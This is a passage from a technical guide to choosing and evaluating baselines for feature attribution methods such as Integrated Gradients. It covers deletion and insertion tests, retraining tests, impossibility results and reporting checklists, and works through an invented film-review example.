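The rank correlation here is 1 − 156/210, or 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. The top three tokens are "not", "very" and "good" with the mask baseline, and "not", "the" and "very" with the zero baseline. Two of the three match, so the top-k overlap for k = 3 is 0.67.

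Sharing two of the top three tokens is weak evidence of agreement when the text has only six tokens. Two random rankings of n tokens share k²/n of their top k on average, which is 1.5 tokens here. In a text of 200 tokens, the same overlap would be strong agreement, because the average by chance would be 0.045.

A rank correlation counts every feature equally, so thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can dominate it. Top-k overlap ignores every feature ranked below the top k. The analyst should fix k in advance to avoid picking the value that gives the most favorable result.

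Ranking these tokens by absolute value instead of signed value raises the correlation to 0.43, but hides that "good" switched from supporting the label to opposing it.

Neither measure has an agreed cutoff. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If two baselines are meant to represent the same thing, the attributions one method produces with them should probably agree better than that.

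### Repeating the draw and editing the input

For baselines drawn at random, such as background sets, noise and DNA shuffles, analysts can better judge the effect of changing the baseline if they repeat the calculation with several independent draws. If the maps from two draws of 100 patients have a correlation of 0.7, then a correlation of 0.7 between a map from patients and a map from another baseline is no evidence that the choice of baseline matters. The analyst needs more patients in each draw to test whether it does.

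Editing the input then checks the highlights against the model itself. In the invented example:

| Edited sentence | Output | Change from 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "this film was not very good" | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| "the film was very good" | −2.6 | −5.6 |
| "the film was not very long" | 0.4 | −2.6 |

The first edit does not support the high score that "the" received with the zero baseline. The second confirms the importance of "not", which ranked first with both baselines. The third suggests that "good" supports the label in this sentence, presumably because "not" comes before it. This agrees with the result from the mask baseline but not the zero baseline.

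These changes in output needn't equal the scores, because each edit makes a new comparison and the words interact. If two words could substitute for each other, the analyst should remove each one alone and then both together. Editing a few low-scored words is a useful control. If changing "was" to "is" moved the output as much as removing "not", the highlights would be a poor guide to which words affect the output.

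### How researchers rank baselines

The procedure above shows whether two baselines disagree, but not which one is better. Researchers have mostly used four kinds of test for that:

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | How fast the output falls when the top-scored features go first | It depends on what replaces them |
| Insertion | How fast the output rises when the top-scored features go into a blank input first | It depends on the blank |
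| Planted ground truth | Whether the top scores land on features that researchers planted | Real features may behave differently |
| Human judgement | Whether the top scores land where people would look | The model may look elsewhere |

Planted features, such as the shortcut tokens for BERT and the simulated DNA motifs, come closest to providing a known answer to check attributions against. Sarpong and Commey point out that the planted feature must match the kind of error the analyst is looking for. Planting single invented words is a poor test for a model that relies on sentence length.

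Human judgement is easier to collect. In one test based on it, a map gets a point if its top-scored pixel lies inside the labeled object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the ResNet-18 classifier, this happened 56% of the time for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 68% for the spectral version. But if a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, an accurate map should score the water highest and get no point.

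A separate check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. This catches methods whose maps mostly reproduce the input, but it can also mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes images of digits altered with scattered noise whose brightness reveals the correct label. On this data, which the researchers designed for the purpose, a network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained network produced maps that looked the same.

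### Tests that favor their own baseline

Deletion tests are the most common, and they have a circular flaw. To delete a feature, the test has to put something in its place, and that replacement is itself a baseline. Take a model that adds two features, x₁ + x₂, with the input (0.9, 0.6). The averages in the data are 0.8 and 0.1:

| Baseline for the scores | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Feature deleted first |
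|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.9 | 0.6 | x₁ |
| Averages | 0.1 | 0.5 | x₂ |

Now delete the top-scored feature and see how far the output falls:

| Baseline for the scores | Fall when zero replaces the feature | Fall when its average replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Averages | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Each baseline performs best on the test that replaces features with that baseline's values. This must happen in a linear model, because the drop in output from setting a feature to some value equals the feature's attribution score with that value as the baseline. Deep networks don't follow this rule as strictly, but the blurred baseline did well when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that the effect occurs in them too.

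*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two measures for testing language model attributions that treat each token's score as a probability. One keeps the token with that probability, and the other removes it with that probability. Both measures replace removed tokens with zero embeddings, then divide the result by the effect of setting the whole text to zero.

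Huang and Chan found a further bias from the size of the scores. Suppose method A scores four tokens 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B scores them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the tokens identically, but A keeps 2 tokens on average and B only 1.2, so A can look better at keeping the important words just because it keeps more words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power gives all methods the same average score. For an average of 0.5, B's scores need a power of 0.5, which turns them into A's scores.

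This correction equalizes how many tokens are kept, but the others are still replaced with zeros, so any advantage for scores computed against a zero baseline probably remains.

### Deleting in several ways, or retraining

The simplest remedy is to run the deletion test with several replacements and report all the results. A baseline has only weak support unless it does well with other replacements as well as its own. Neither baseline in the two-feature example passes this test. In deletion tests on Gemma language models, large differences between methods vanished when the replacement was padding instead of zeros.

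Another remedy combines deletion with insertion. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses DiffID, which is the average confidence during insertion minus the average confidence during deletion. The subtraction is meant to cancel distortions from showing the model altered images. For ordinary Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18, the average was 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, giving a DiffID of 0.159.

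Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score can cancel a distortion that raises or lowers both curves equally, but not the advantage of a baseline that matches the replacement value. In the two-feature example with zeros as the replacement, inserting x₁ first gives an output of 0.9 and deleting it first leaves 0.6, for a difference of 0.3. With x₂ first, the difference is −0.3. The zero baseline, which ranks x₁ first, therefore leads by 0.6 on the combined score, compared with 0.3 on either test alone.

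Retraining addresses the separate problem that the model has never seen images with missing pixels. A test called ROAR removes the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The new model can learn to ignore the replacement value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, removing the half of the pixels that Spectral Integrated Gradients scored highest cut accuracy to about 30%, lower than with any other method tested.

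Retraining takes extra compute, and it tests a different model from the one the analyst wanted to explain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two closely related features, where the original model uses only the first. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to the first feature. But when that feature is removed, the retrained model can learn the same thing from the second, so accuracy barely falls and the accurate attribution scores poorly.

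The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the object's class, for example when the hole is shaped like a dog. The ROAD test fills the gaps in a way that limits this, and it ranks methods differently from DiffID. On ResNet-18, SAMP came third of ten on DiffID but eighth on ROAD, while ordinary Integrated Gradients rose from eighth to fourth. Neither ranking is obviously right, so a claim that one baseline beats another needs support from more than one test.

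### A published sensitivity report

Few papers on new attribution methods show what happens when the baseline changes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* does, in the comparison of three baselines described earlier, where the DiffID of ordinary Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.156 with zeros to 0.304 with a blurred baseline. The paper also summarizes each method by its average over the three baselines and by its range, the highest score minus the lowest:

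| Method | Average DiffID | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| GIG | 0.292 | 0.078 |
| SIG | 0.328 | 0.032 |

The range is wide enough to change how Integrated Gradients ranks against other methods. In the paper's main comparison, ordinary Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros ranks eighth of ten methods on ResNet-18. A DiffID of 0.304 would have put it third. The two experiments gave slightly different figures for the zero baseline, but the difference is far too small to affect these rankings.

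Two baselines could highlight different pixels and still get the same DiffID, so a small range doesn't mean that the maps look alike. The table should therefore appear with a direct comparison of the maps. The paper also doesn't state what replaces the deleted pixels, which makes it hard to judge whether the blurred baseline had an unfair advantage.

The choice of which output to explain mattered nearly as much as the baseline. Explaining logits instead of probabilities lowered SIG's DiffID by 0.129 on average over nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The paper attributes the drop to unstable gradients, but DiffID tracks the model's confidence, so it may favor attributions computed for probabilities.

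### What no baseline can reveal

Even if several baselines give almost the same map, we can't infer from it that raising the top-scored feature a little would raise the output. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at such inferences.

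Two models with a single feature show why. In Model A, the output is x. Model B follows Model A up to x = 0.5, climbs faster to reach 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1. The input is 1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output at 1 (the input) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Attribution with baseline 0 | 1 | 1 |
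| Attribution with baseline 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising x helps in Model A and hurts in Model B, but the two models have the same attributions with either baseline. Any rule for guessing the effect from the attributions must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. DeepSHAP gives the same scores, because completeness alone determines the score when a model has only one feature. Linearity extends the argument to larger models that add up separate terms for different features. Each feature's score depends only on its own term, and each term can have a bend like Model B's that the scores don't reveal.

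The theorem also assumes that the possible models are moderately varied, which neural networks easily satisfy. The argument relies on changing the model's behavior somewhere between the baseline and the input, so it no longer works if the baseline lies inside the small region the question is about.

The result applies to several popular uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it shouldn't rely on, and advising people how to get a different decision. For example, a large score for income doesn't guarantee that a slightly higher income would help a rejected applicant. A feature could also score zero even though the model uses it, because the model's output could rise and then fall back to the same level between the baseline and the input.

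This describes the worst case. Attributions from real networks often beat random rankings in deletion tests, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a particular network behaves more like Model A or Model B.

The scores still correctly divide up the difference between two outputs, which is all they are defined to do. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by its change from the baseline gives its coefficient, which predicts the effect of any change in that feature. A plain gradient describes the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than more complex attribution methods. Here, one run at x = 1.1 is enough to tell the models apart, which is why the procedure above ends by editing the input.

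### Where published guidance disagrees

Recent advice agrees that researchers should state their baseline, but not on which one to use:

| Guidance | Preferred baseline | How to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Morasso and colleagues, 2025 | The nearest realistic input on which a two-class model is undecided | Whether the path stays on one side of the decision boundary |
| Sarpong and Commey, 2026 | Whatever fits the question, though rarely zeros for images | At least one test of accuracy and one of stability |
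| Cui and Fan, 2026 | Zeros | The gap in the sum |

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) look for baselines on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 50%. Their search starts from a real example and steps towards randomly chosen examples of the other class, taking smaller steps as the prediction approaches 50%. The analyst repeats this to collect many boundary points and uses the one closest to the input, because the path from a distant point may cross the boundary again and mix gradients from unrelated parts of the model.

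A baseline at the nearest point on the decision boundary suits the question "What is the smallest change that would leave the model undecided?" In a linear model, however, it gives every input the same percentage split between features. The shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the score multiplies that change by the weight again. With weights of 2 and 1, the scores are always split 80–20, even for an input with an extreme value of the second feature. The scores for the predicted class are also all positive, so Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the average gradients and the differences from the baseline separately to see the direction of each feature's effect.

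They tested the method only on synthetic data with two classes. The most complex dataset had 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. The main checks showed that the search finds the boundary, but they did not show that the resulting attributions are more accurate than others.

Cui and Fan reject deletion tests as too crude. They would judge explanations by how closely the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but explanations can pass that check with any baseline.

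Sarpong and Commey take the most useful position, which is that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers don't state the baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones. Their checklist has ten items:

1. The model and the output to explain
2. The features, and any processing of the scores before display
3. The baseline or background set
4. What it means for a feature to be absent
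5. The path or sampling method
6. The axioms that the method satisfies
7. The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining error
8. The result of a randomization check
9. One measure of accuracy and one of stability
10. Known problems that could apply

The survey illustrates its checklist with Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, using a blurred baseline and 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The stability measure is the largest change in the scores when the input changes slightly. No item on the checklist, including this measure, requires a second baseline, so a study could complete it without testing whether the regions it highlights depend on the blur. The example also gives an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the image that insertion starts from, although the survey warns that this choice matters.

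### What a report should state

A short report can fill these gaps by adding the output on each baseline, a comparison between baselines and the results of some edits. Here is one for the invented film review, with made-up settings:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Why "negative" instead of "positive", compared with a text whose words are hidden? |
| Output | Logit for "negative" minus logit for "positive", 3.0 on the input |
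| Features and display | One score per token, adding the embedding numbers with their signs, with no rescaling |
| Baselines | Mask embeddings and zero embeddings, with the special tokens left in place |
| Output on each baseline | 0.2 with masks and 1.0 with zeros |
| Method and accuracy | Integrated Gradients on a straight path with 200 steps, with convergence deltas below 0.01 |
| Random draws | None here; otherwise the source and size of the background set, and the variation between draws |
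| Agreement between baselines | Rank correlation 0.26, with two of the top three tokens in common |
| Edits | Removing "not" lowers the output by 5.6, and changing "the" to "this" lowers it by 0.1 |
| Conclusion | "Not" is important with both baselines and in the edit, but the high score for "the" appears only with zeros |
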